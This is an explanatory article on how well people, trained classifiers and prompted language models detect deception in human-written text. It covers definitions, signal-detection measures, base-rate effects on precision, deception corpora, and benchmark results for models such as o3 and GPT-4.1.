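# How well language models judge deception in text

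## What deception is and how a judge of it is scored

Deception detection is the task of deciding whether someone is trying to make others believe something false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) gathered 206 reports of psychology experiments, the oldest from 1941, in which people watched, heard or read strangers' statements and said which were lies. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots, whether a product review, witness statement, chat message or social-media post is deceptive. How well the models do depends partly on what counts as deception, and even more on how their answers are scored.

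### Falsehoods, mistakes, lies and palters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement itself can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but Ibbieta still lied because he believed his statement was false.

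A false statement need not be a lie. In the encyclopedia's example, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" when she is. If the servant expects the visitor to hear this as a polite way of saying that the moment is inconvenient, he isn't trying to plant a false belief. Someone who makes an honest mistake isn't trying to do so either, as when George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and wrongly believes it himself.

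Some true statements are meant to mislead, and philosophers call these palters. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before and is trying to make John think she hasn't seen him.

Deception here means communicating in order to make someone believe what the communicator thinks is false. This includes lies and palters but excludes polite formulas and honest mistakes. Many philosophers reject dictionary definitions such as "to cause to believe what is false" because they would make a deceiver of anyone who passes on a wrong date in good faith. Philosophers also tend to say that nobody has been deceived until a false belief results, but a judge of texts rarely knows whether a reader was fooled.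 Detection research therefore needs to count deliberate attempts whether or not they succeed, as the psychologist Aldert Vrij does in the definition the encyclopedia quotes. A sincere statement is one that its author believes, correct or not. Palters are awkward to classify because Mary's answer is sincere in this sense, yet it is deceptive because of what John will infer from it. Most experiments avoid the problem by asking people either to tell the truth or to make something up.

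Deception detection and fact-checking are therefore different tasks. A fact-checker compares a statement with the world, while a judge of deception has to compare it with what the speaker believed. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* gives the example of a politician who believes a patently false claim. The claim fails the fact-check, but the politician hasn't lied. The two tasks often overlap, since many lies are also false, but a system that is good at one can be poor at the other. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) draws on a corpus that deliberately separates belief from fact.

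Scoring a judge also requires independent knowledge of who was lying, called the ground truth. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) argues that ground truth should rest on direct evidence rather than inference, because people make many errors when they guess which texts are deceptive. Direct evidence is easiest to get in the laboratory, but lies told there are the least like those told in real life.

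### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once the ground truth is in hand, every verdict on a statement (a veracity judgment) falls into one of four cells.

| | Verdict: deceptive | Verdict: truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is deceptive | hit (H) | miss (M) |
| Statement is truthful | false alarm (F) | correct acceptance (C) |

Lie accuracy is the share of deceptive statements that the judge calls deceptive, H / (H + M). Truth accuracy is the share of truthful statements that the judge calls truthful, C / (C + F). The false-positive rate is the share of truthful statements that the judge calls deceptive, F / (C + F). A judge with a high false-positive rate is over-flagging.

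Precision is H / (H + F), the share of flagged statements that are deceptive. It is calculated down the column instead of along the row. People often confuse it with lie accuracy, but a judge can catch nine lies in ten and still be wrong about most of the statements it flags, if enough of the statements it judges are sincere.

Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements truthful whether or not they are, and lie bias is the opposite tendency. The usual measure of truth bias is the share of all statements that the judge accepts as truthful, (M + C) / (H + M + F + C). *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), a study of language models, follows the common convention of counting anything above 50% as truth bias. This threshold makes sense only when about half the statements are lies. If one statement in fifty is a lie, a judge that makes no mistakes accepts 98% of the statements and would be wrongly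 classed as biased.

Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off at which to flag a text as deceptive. Each cut-off gives its own version of the table. Plotting lie accuracy against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off produces a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

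### Telling lies apart versus being quick to accuse

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, keeps two things apart that percentages tend to blur: how well a judge can tell lies from truths, and how readily it accuses. Suppose that every statement leaves the judge with some impression of dishonesty, faint or strong. Lies leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions scatter, so lies and truths form two overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and calls everything above it a lie. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

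d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is lie accuracy, and the false-alarm rate is one minus truth accuracy. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious the judge is. Changing the threshold for calling a statement a lie raises or lowers both rates together but does not change d′.

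Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which courts in several countries admit, shows how much the threshold matters. An assessor checks a statement for features that supposedly mark real memories, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report the method's error rates under an optimistic estimate of its power. A threshold that catches 95% of lies also flags 75% of true statements, while one that flags only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies. Both pairs of numbers give a d′ just under 1, so the method discriminates about equally well at either threshold, even though its lie accuracy is very different.

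Where a judge sets the threshold should depend on how serious each kind of error is. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, contrast a police officer, for whom believing a liar seems the worse mistake, with someone who might lose a friend by making a false accusation. This fits earlier work they cite, in which teachers showed a truth bias while police officers and prisoners showed a lie bias. Their own experiment provides weaker evidence. In an online study, 156 Germans judged videos of students describing films. Among those who had just read about the social importance of honesty, participants who had also written about their own death judged 51% of the videos truthful, compared with 55% for participants who had written about television. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, although the wider pattern across the four experimental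 groups was.

### The human baseline

Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, which covers 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages, is still the standard benchmark for human performance. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages were usually videos with sound that lasted under a minute. The judges had no polygraph, no special training and no chance to look anything up.

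The judges were right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results clustered tightly across the 292 groups of judges. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The judges correctly identified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies, and they believed about 57% of all the statements they heard. Levine, who developed truth-default theory, calls the gap between truth accuracy and lie accuracy the veracity effect.

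The unrounded figures give a d′ of z(0.4755) − z(0.3866), or −0.06 + 0.29, which is about 0.23. Bond and DePaulo, who calculated d′ group by group, got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. A d′ of this size corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.56. (Their paper also gives an effect size of about 0.40, but that figure is divided by the spread between judges, so it is not comparable with d′.) A judge with the reverse record, right on 61% of lies and 47% of truths, would seem more sceptical but have the same d′. People are more accurate on truths than on lies because of where they set the threshold for calling a statement a lie.

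In studies where judges caught more lies, they tended to recognise fewer truths, with a correlation of −0.53. Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in the judges' threshold for calling something a lie, and hardly at all in how well the judges tell lies from truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews evidence that individuals don't differ much in ability either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises the research as finding no significant gain from professional experience such as police work.

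A baseline built largely on video is mostly a fair one for a machine that reads text. Bond and DePaulo found that people did worst with silent video and about equally well with transcripts, sound alone, and sound with picture. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) gave 246 people eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented, as transcripts, audio or video. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, and people again did better on truths than on lies. The baseline may be less fair for how often people believe what they are told, because in the few studies that compared the two directly, Bond and DePaulo found that people believed transcripts somewhat less often than video with sound.

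A bigger reservation about the familiar 54% accuracy figure is that it comes mostly from tests with equal numbers of lies and truths, a mix that is seldom found outside the laboratory. Of the 384 groups in the meta-analysis, 343 judged exactly half lies and half truths. The 54% therefore gives equal weight to accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, which differ. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the nearly universal 50–50 design.

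### Why people believe

The reanalysis starts from communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that they believe others unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistency, or a warning from a third party. Without a trigger, they normally don't consider that a speaker might be lying. Levine at first saw this tendency to believe others, called truth bias, as lazy thinking and the cause of poor lie detection. He later came to see it as useful, which is partly why the theory's name uses "default" rather than "bias".

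Believing people by default is useful largely because lying is infrequent. Survey work that Levine summarises in *Deception and Deception Detection* found that most people seldom lie and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Someone who believes everybody will therefore be right nearly all the time and avoid the effort of checking everything, but will occasionally be fooled. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) states that trust is the better policy only where most people are honest and being duped does little harm. Suspicion is better where deception is common or very damaging.

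If the theory is right, the laboratory figure of 47% for lies overstates people's ability to detect them in one way, because asking "truth or lie?" is itself a trigger for suspicion. Levine points to experiments in which an assistant poses as an ordinary participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy on that lie is close to zero. The figure also understates people's ability in another way, because in daily life people catch most lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession, and the experiments rule both out.

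Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, rely on the adaptive lie detector theory, a rival to the view that people believe by default. It holds that people look for reliable cues and, when they find none, make an educated guess. They guess "truthful" because most communication is honest. Both accounts predict a truth bias for similar reasons, but they differ on whether people are judging at all when nobody has raised the question of honesty.

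Researchers disagree more sharply about what suspicion does. Levine reads the evidence as showing that warning people about deception makes them catch more lies but wrongly doubt more truths, and that the gains and losses cancel out, as they would if only the judges' threshold had shifted. Stel and colleagues found instead that distrust made people worse at judging both truths and lies, so much so that they rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attribute this partly to reliance on false cues. Levine objects that these cues, such as averted eyes, are merely uninformative, so relying on them should move accuracy towards chance. Accuracy well below chance would require cues that point the wrong way or an unusual sample of speakers. Levine's argument seems stronger. Somewhat under a quarter of the groups that Bond and DePaulo collected did score below 50%, but mostly by only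 a few points, whereas the distrustful judges in Stel and colleagues' two studies erred in the wrong direction by roughly one standard deviation in one study and two in the other.

### When lies are rare

Hee Sun Park and Levine turned the point about frequencies into a formula. Let b be the base rate, the share of deceptive statements among all those that the judge sees. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − b) × truth accuracy + b × lie accuracy

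With the human figures and b at 0.5, this gives 54%. An accuracy figure means almost nothing without its base rate, because the same people would be right 61% of the time if one statement in fifty were a lie (b = 0.02) and 49% of the time if nine in ten were. Someone who believes every statement would score 98% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Lie-biased judges show the reverse pattern, with overall accuracy that falls as lies become rarer. In one of a series of experiments, Google's gemini-1.5-flash, now an old model, correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, as MSUToday (2025) reports. The formula puts its accuracy at 52.7%, close to chance, when half the statements are lies, and at 20.8% when one in fifty is a lie. The researchers also tested the model at a realistic base rate, on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, and its accuracy fell to 15.9%,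 according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*.

Accuracy doesn't measure how likely a flagged person is to have lied. For example, a judge that is right on 75% of truths and 75% of lies is much better than the average human. If it screened 1,000 statements, 20 of them lies, it would be expected to flag 15 lies and 245 truths.

| | Flagged as deceptive | Accepted as truthful | Total |
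|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sincere statements | 245 | 735 | 980 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 15 of the 20 lies, but it also flags 245 of the 980 sincere statements. Only 15 of its 260 accusations are correct, a precision of about 6%, although its overall accuracy is 75%. On an even mix of lies and truths, its precision would also be 75%, so a test on that mix would not show how often its accusations are wrong when lies are rare.

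A stricter threshold has limited benefit. This judge has a d′ of about 1.35, nearly six times the human figure, and an AUC of about 0.83. If the bell-curve model holds, a threshold that flags only 1% of sincere statements will catch about 3 of the 20 lies and flag about 10 sincere statements. About three in four flags will still be wrong, and the judge will now miss most of the lies.

A flagged statement has a 6% chance of being a lie, nearly three times the 2% chance before screening. If a flag only means that a person takes a second look, the screening can save time, since the 260 flagged statements are quicker to check than all 1,000 and contain three quarters of the lies. But if a flag means a frozen account or a rejected claim, acting on the flags punishes 245 sincere people to stop 15 liars.

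## Collections of known lies and the classifiers trained on them

People rarely reveal which of their statements are lies, so researchers who need labelled examples usually ask or pay people to make something up, then compare the result with statements they have reason to trust. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a review and meta-analysis by Riccardo Loconte and colleagues, covers 289 reports on detecting deception in text by computer. More than half of them reanalyse an existing collection of texts, so a flaw in one popular collection affects a large share of the published accuracy figures.

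### How researchers obtain lies

The most reused corpus is a set of hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues began in 2011 and later enlarged to 1,600. The truthful half comes from TripAdvisor and five other websites, including Expedia and Yelp. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the fake half for pay. A quarter of the reports in the meta-analysis use these reviews. Because only the fake reviews come from Mechanical Turk, a classifier can score well by distinguishing its workers from the websites' ordinary users, without learning anything about deception. Published results on these reviews may therefore be too high, according to the meta-analysis. The truthful labels are also partly assumed, since some of the website reviews may be fake.

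When the same people write both the truths and the lies, the two sets don't differ in origin. In 2020, Capuozzo and colleagues asked people to write about five topics, including abortion and the legalisation of cannabis, sometimes giving their real view and sometimes arguing for one they didn't hold. The English part of the corpus has 2,500 texts. The Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D) does the same with feelings about other people. In its 320 recorded statements, speakers describe someone they like or dislike, and in half of them they lie about which it is. The labels in both corpora depend on people having a settled attitude and following the instructions. Someone undecided about cannabis, for example, isn't clearly lying whichever side they argue.

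*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) used a corpus of 5,506 stories from research on storytelling by Sap and colleagues. Some people recounted something that had happened to them, and others invented a story on a topic they were given. On the topic of going to a concert with a boyfriend, one writer recalled seeing Phil Lesh at Red Rocks, and another made up an anniversary surprise. The corpus shows how invented stories differ from remembered ones, which is slightly different from deception, because someone who makes up a story on request may not be trying to make anyone believe it.

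For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 statements about people's plans. The liars had to describe an activity that they were not really planning. One of them, given the topic of swimming with a daughter, wrote about an 8-year-old who gets up at 5 am to watch cartoons. The trip is invented, but the daughter and the cartoons may be real. The meta-analysis cites evidence that people often base lies on similar things that did happen to them, and that they also add false details to accounts that are supposed to be true. Knowing that a writer was told to lie therefore doesn't show how much of the text is false.

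Courtroom recordings contain lies that people told for their own reasons, with a lot to lose. In 2015, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published a corpus of 121 clips from trials, with labels based on the verdicts. Verdicts are unreliable labels for individual statements, because guilty defendants say many true things on the stand and courts sometimes convict innocent people. Courts also reach verdicts partly by deciding who sounds honest, so a classifier that reproduces the labels may be reproducing the court's impressions. With only 121 clips, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

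The meta-analysis sorts ground truth into grades according to how directly researchers know who lied.

| Grade of ground truth | Basis of the label | Examples | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | Researchers can check the statement itself | Describing an object or a video; a staged crime | 12% |
| Clear but not verifiable | Researchers told the person to lie | Invented memories, plans and opinions | 38% |
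| Directly inferred | A plausible stand-in for the truth | A court's decision | 13% |
| Indirectly inferred | An unreliable stand-in | Someone's impression that a text is fake | 13% |

The remaining reports mix grades or don't give enough information. The last grade treats people's guesses as the correct answers, although people are bad at spotting lies. *Deception detection with machine learning* (2023), a review of 81 studies by Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, concluded that labelled data from real life are scarce.

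### Verbal cues and how software counts them

Psychologists have several theories about how a liar's language should differ from a truth-teller's. According to the distancing account, liars are uncomfortable and keep themselves out of the story, so they write "I" less often and "he" or "they" more often. Cognitive load theory predicts that lies will be shorter and simpler, because it takes effort to invent a story, keep it consistent and seem credible. Reality monitoring, which comes from memory research, holds that memories of real events are full of sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, while invented events carry more traces of the thinking that produced them. The verifiability approach predicts that liars will avoid details that someone could check, such as a phone call, a receipt or a named companion.

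Software can count all of these, and Loconte, Russo and colleagues turned them into 26 measurements. Most come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as "I" words, words about seeing, or words about reasoning. Self-reference is the "I" percentage plus the "we" percentage. The reality-monitoring score adds the percentages for perception, for space, time and motion, and for emotion, then subtracts the percentage for thinking. A second program estimates verifiable detail by picking out people's names, places, times and quantities. Word counts, sentence counts and readability formulas measure cognitive load. Another measurement is the average concreteness of the text's content words, based on a list of human ratings.

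Each of these cues is weak on its own. Researchers express a cue's strength as g, the difference between its average in truths and its average in lies, measured in standard deviations, which makes it comparable to d′. If truths and lies are equally common, a judge relying on one cue can expect an accuracy of Φ(g/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The meta-analysis cites earlier work that found a g of 0.26 for cues counted with programs such as LIWC, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%, barely above the human average. Verifiable details have a g of 0.49, which gives 59.7%. Combining several cues could in theory reach about 68%, and trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%.

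Counting words may be a poor way of measuring detail. Loconte, Russo and colleagues cite experiments by Verschuere and colleagues in which people judged whether statements were true only by how detailed they were, and were right between 59% and 79% of the time. A reader can tell whether a detail adds anything to the story, which counting place names doesn't measure.

Training in a cue system doesn't reliably help. In *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (2025), Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues gave lay people and forensic experts the same 62 interview transcripts, 30 of them deceptive. The lay judges were right 54.7% of the time, and the experts, who had learned to score reality-monitoring criteria, were right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then trained classifiers on those criteria to see whether the experts had combined their scores badly, but the classifiers didn't significantly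 beat the human judges either. This suggests that the criteria carried little information about these particular interviews. Adding cognitive-load measures raised classifier accuracy to 69.4%, and letting an algorithm choose from a wide range of language features raised it to 77.3%. The difference between those last two figures is about five of the 62 transcripts.

A deeper problem is that a cue that is more common in one kind of lie than in truthful text can be less common in another kind. Loconte, Russo and colleagues show the extent of these reversals by comparing the opinion, memory and plan corpora.

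| Cue | Opinions | Memories | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 67 in truths, 51 in lies | 270 in truths, 241 in lies | 47 in truths, 54 in lies |
| Concrete words | More in lies | More in truths | More in truths |
| Words for place, time and motion | More in lies | More in truths | More in truths |
| Words about thinking | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |
| References to oneself | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |

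In every row, lies differ from truths in opposite directions for opinions and plans. Some of these reversals make sense after the fact. A person explaining what they really think about abortion will weigh reasons, and so use abstract words and words about thinking, while a person describing a real trip to the pool will mention times and places. The self-reference results are harder to reconcile with the distancing account, which predicts fewer uses of "I" in lies of every kind. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people inventing memories and plans may add personal references to seem more credible. Most of these differences are small, but they mean that a rule such as "liars give fewer concrete details" can be right for one sort of text and wrong for another.

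### What trained classifiers reach

A classifier can learn to detect lies from labelled examples, without a theory of lying. The simplest kind counts how often each word appears in each text and gives the word a weight according to whether it turns up more in the truths or in the lies. Adding up the weights for a new text gives a probability that it is deceptive. A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and further training on labelled truths and lies adjusts the model's internal weights. In either case, the texts used for testing have to be kept out of training. The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, splits the corpus into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test.

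The studies that Constâncio and colleagues reviewed report accuracies from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. Text-only results include 94% on the hotel reviews by Ott and colleagues, 98% on messages from an online game of Mafia, and 65% on stories by volunteers. The 94% can't be taken at face value because of how the hotel reviews were produced.

The best overall figure comes from the meta-analysis, which pools 3,653 classification models from 161 reports and 97 datasets. It estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of truths and lies, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. If the errors fall equally on truths and lies, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, far better than the 0.24 for unaided people. The average classifier is almost exactly as accurate as the imaginary judge in the previous section, so if one statement in fifty were a lie, only about 6% of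 the statements it labeled as lies would be lies.

The classifiers in the meta-analysis performed poorly when one class was much more common than the other. When 90% of the texts belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved by always choosing the more common class.

Better algorithms have made little difference. Replacing word-category counts with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, added 1.5 percentage points. Fine-tuned classifiers based on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical ones. Large language models did 1.2 points worse, probably because researchers mostly prompted them for a verdict without training them for the task.

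The choice of data matters much more. After adjusting for other features of the studies, the meta-analysis predicts an accuracy of 62% for experiments done in person and 85% for online studies that did not fully randomize who lied. The hotel reviews belong to the second group, where the typical study has 1,600 texts, the same number as the hotel corpus. The meta-analysis suggests that online studies do better because they supply more training data. That may be part of the reason, but a corpus whose truths and lies come from different sources would produce the same pattern.

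These adjusted figures are only rough. For texts with the least reliable labels, the same analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far below guessing. The paper's explanation is that such labels occur almost only in one type of online data, so its statistical model can't separate the effect of label reliability from that of data type. The general finding that datasets matter is better supported, because 87% of the variation left after all the adjustments is between datasets.

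Loconte and colleagues also argue that 70–75% is a ceiling. Hand-scored methods average about 70%, and interviews designed to increase the mental effort of lying average 71%, so quite different approaches reach similar accuracy. The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence for the average, because the pooled figure includes many old techniques and labeling errors lower the measured accuracy of every method. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect judge will appear 90% accurate. Large language models account for only 12 of the reports in the analysis, and the examples given, such as GPT-4.5 and Llama-2, are well behind current systems. Still, 25 years of better software, applied to much the same collections of lies, have raised accuracy very little.

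### Testing a classifier on an unfamiliar kind of lie

Cross-validation tests a classifier on texts it wasn't trained on, but those texts come from the same corpus. Someone who wants to use the classifier on insurance claims needs to know how well it works on texts written by different people for a different purpose. Only 24% of the 6,136 models in the review were tested on an independent dataset.

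Loconte, Russo and colleagues tested this with FLAN-T5, a free Google language model that was small even by 2023 standards. They fine-tuned it on the opinions, memories and plans in three scenarios. In Scenario 1, they trained and tested a separate copy of the model on each corpus. In Scenario 2, they trained it on two corpora and tested it on the third. In Scenario 3, they trained it on all three and tested it on held-out texts from each. Whenever they split a corpus, they kept all of a person's opinions in the same part, so that the model couldn't gain from recognising a writer's style.

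The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the larger of the two versions tested. The first column of figures gives the results for a simple word-counting classifier trained and tested on the same corpus.

| Tested on | Word counts | Scenario 1: same corpus | Scenario 2: the other two | Scenario 3: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 76.2 | 82.6 | 49.4 | 82.7 |
| Memories | 57.6 | 80.6 | 54.2 | 79.9 |
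| Plans | 67.1 | 71.5 | 55.7 | 72.3 |

FLAN-T5 did well on the kinds of text it had been trained on. Its gain over word counts was largest for memories, at 23 percentage points, perhaps because those stories are long and word counts miss much of their content. On plans, it was only slightly better than the classifiers others had built for that corpus, which reached 69% to 71%. Human judges of such plans did no better than chance, according to *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*.

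Nearly all of this ability disappeared in Scenario 2. Accuracy on opinions fell by 33 points, to just under 50%. Accuracy on memories and plans was slightly higher than luck would explain, given the number of texts, but no higher than untrained people achieve. The smaller version of the model did about as badly, at 53% to 55%.

Scores appear to recover in Scenario 3, where the test texts came from the same three corpora as the training texts. A model could get these scores by identifying which corpus a text belongs to and applying a separate rule for each. Loconte and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the model can generalise across contexts, but it shows only that one model can hold several such rules at once. Scenario 3 does not test how the model would do on a fourth kind of lie.

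Of the two main explanations for the failure in Scenario 2, Loconte and colleagues favour the view that no universal rule of deception exists, because people lie about opinions, memories and plans in different ways. The reversed cues support this view. A model trained on memories and plans would have learned that lies contain more self-reference and fewer concrete words. The opposite is true of lies about opinions, and the model did worst on opinions.

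The other explanation is that the classifier had learned how each corpus was made. Recalling an event and inventing one are different tasks, which can produce differences in the text unrelated to deception. Invented stories may be shorter, for example, because making up a long story is more work than remembering one and paid participants have a reason to stop early. In Scenario 3, the researchers found that the truths and lies FLAN-T5 classified correctly differed mainly in length, complexity and analytical style. Among the texts it misclassified, truths and lies showed almost no consistent difference in style. The model seems to have relied on features that would change if participants had more time, better pay or a minimum word count.

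Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but accuracy figures alone don't show how much each contributes. Separating them requires corpora whose truths and lies differ only in honesty. This is the reasoning behind DeFaBel, a corpus that separates what writers believe from what is true. Whichever explanation matters more, a high score on one corpus is no evidence that a classifier will work on texts from elsewhere.

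The meta-analysis finds a much smaller penalty for new data, 4.7 percentage points on average, than the FLAN-T5 experiment's falls of 16 to 33 points, but the two figures measure different things. The meta-analysis counts any separate dataset as new, even one containing the same kind of text, and it mostly compares different models in different studies. The FLAN-T5 experiment kept the same model and changed the kind of lie. Other work that the meta-analysis cites found that accuracy fell to chance when a classifier moved from deceptive opinions to deceptive intentions, and that cues learned in one language often fail in another.

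### False details inside true accounts

In almost all of these corpora, people were asked to invent their lies from start to finish. Of the 289 reports in the meta-analysis, 64% are about pure fabrication and five deal mainly with embedded lies, in which someone tells a mostly true story and changes the part that matters. A suspect might describe a real evening accurately but leave out or move a single hour. Research on everyday lying suggests that embedded lies are more common than pure fabrication. They also appeal to liars, who can use real places, times and feelings for most of the account.

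*Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026) reports a study of such lies. Participants chose an event from their lives, described it truthfully and also wrote a deceptive account. The corpus has 2,088 statements, with the false parts marked. This design removes several of the shortcuts a classifier could use, because the same people write about the same sort of event in both conditions and most of the deceptive text is true.

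The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, reached 64%. FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, had averaged 79% across the three corpora of complete fabrications. The two studies used different texts, so the 15-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much harder embedded lies are, but the larger and newer model would be expected to score higher. Loconte attributes the difficulty to the truthful material around the lie.

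A score of 64% is better than the human average, though that average comes from people judging other material. A classifier with this score would be of little use for screening. If one statement in fifty contained an embedded lie and the classifier were equally accurate on truths and lies, fewer than 4% of the statements it flagged would contain one.

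## Language models asked to judge statements directly

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, a prompted language model does not need labelled truths and lies to learn from. The user pastes in a statement and asks whether it is deceptive, either with no examples (zero-shot) or after showing the model a few statements with the right verdicts (few-shot). People do the same when they ask a chatbot about a suspicious message. Most published scores are for models from 2023 to 2025, and they differ so much between models that no single score represents language models in general.

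### Early models believed almost everything

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 veracity judgments by people and language models. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all from 2022 or 2023. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of the statements truthful. The models judged 67% to 99% of them truthful, depending on the wording of the question. GPT-4 also failed to suspect deception when it wasn't asked about honesty, which is how truth-default theory predicts people will behave.

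*Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, a follow-up by Emilio Barkett and colleagues, breaks the results down by prompt. When the prompt asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, the models caught about 1% of lies. Mentioning that the text might be deceptive raised this only to 4.5%. Telling the models that half the statements were deceptive raised it to 44.7%, while truth accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 78%. Those two figures give a d′ of 0.64, whereas people given the same hint had a d′ of almost exactly zero. Even these early models could tell some lies from truths, but they rarely answered "deceptive" unless the prompt told them that half the statements were.

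### How wording and model type change the verdicts

For their own experiment, Barkett and colleagues took 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, from the corpus that Ott and colleagues started. Eight models judged each review under the same three kinds of prompt, making 4,800 judgments in all. Each cell below gives truth accuracy and lie accuracy in per cent, with the implied d′ in brackets.

| Model and release date | Neutral question | Deception mentioned | Told that half are deceptive |
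|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025), reasoning | 75 / 59 (0.9) | 74 / 75 (1.3) | 74 / 60 (0.9) |
| o4-mini (April 2025), reasoning | 96 / 7 (0.3) | 98 / 8 (0.6) | 85 / 32 (0.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), reasoning | 86 / 53 (1.2) | 39 / 80 (0.6) | 52 / 74 (0.7) |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), reasoning | 95 / 10 (0.4) | 80 / 42 (0.6) | 81 / 32 (0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 99 / 10 (1.0) | 98 / 12 (0.9) | 97 / 27 (1.3) |
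| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 92 / 33 (1.0) | 74 / 43 (0.5) | 61 / 50 (0.3) |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 64 / 44 (0.2) | 54 / 47 (0.0) | 55 / 50 (0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 58 / 52 (0.3) | 53 / 50 (0.1) | 22 / 79 (0.0) |

The best result belongs to OpenAI's o3 under the prompt that mentioned deception. It was right about 74.5% of the reviews and judged 49.5% of them truthful, so it had almost no bias either way. It caught 75% of the fake reviews and flagged 26% of the real ones:

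d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.26) = 0.675 + 0.643 = 1.32

This is more than five times the human figure of 0.24, though that was measured on other material. Part of the result is probably luck, since the accuracy has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way with only 200 reviews, and o3 scored 67% under each of the other two prompts.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same month, seems to have separated fake reviews from real ones about as well as o3 did, but with a much higher threshold for calling one fake. Under the same prompt, its accuracy was far lower, at 55%, and it judged 93% of the reviews truthful. Its d′ was about 0.9, and rose to about 1.3 when the prompt gave the base rate. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1's d′ depends on the one to three real reviews that it flagged as fake under each prompt.

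GPT-4.1's tendency to flag few texts would be an advantage where lies are rare. When given the base rate, it caught 27% of the fake reviews and flagged 3% of the real ones. At those rates, if it screened 1,000 reviews of which 20 were fake, it would flag about 5 fakes and 29 real reviews, a precision of about 16%. At its best rates, o3 would catch 15 of the fakes but flag 255 real reviews, a precision of 6%. But GPT-4.1's 3% rate comes from only 100 real reviews, so its true false-positive rate could be 8%, which would eliminate its advantage.

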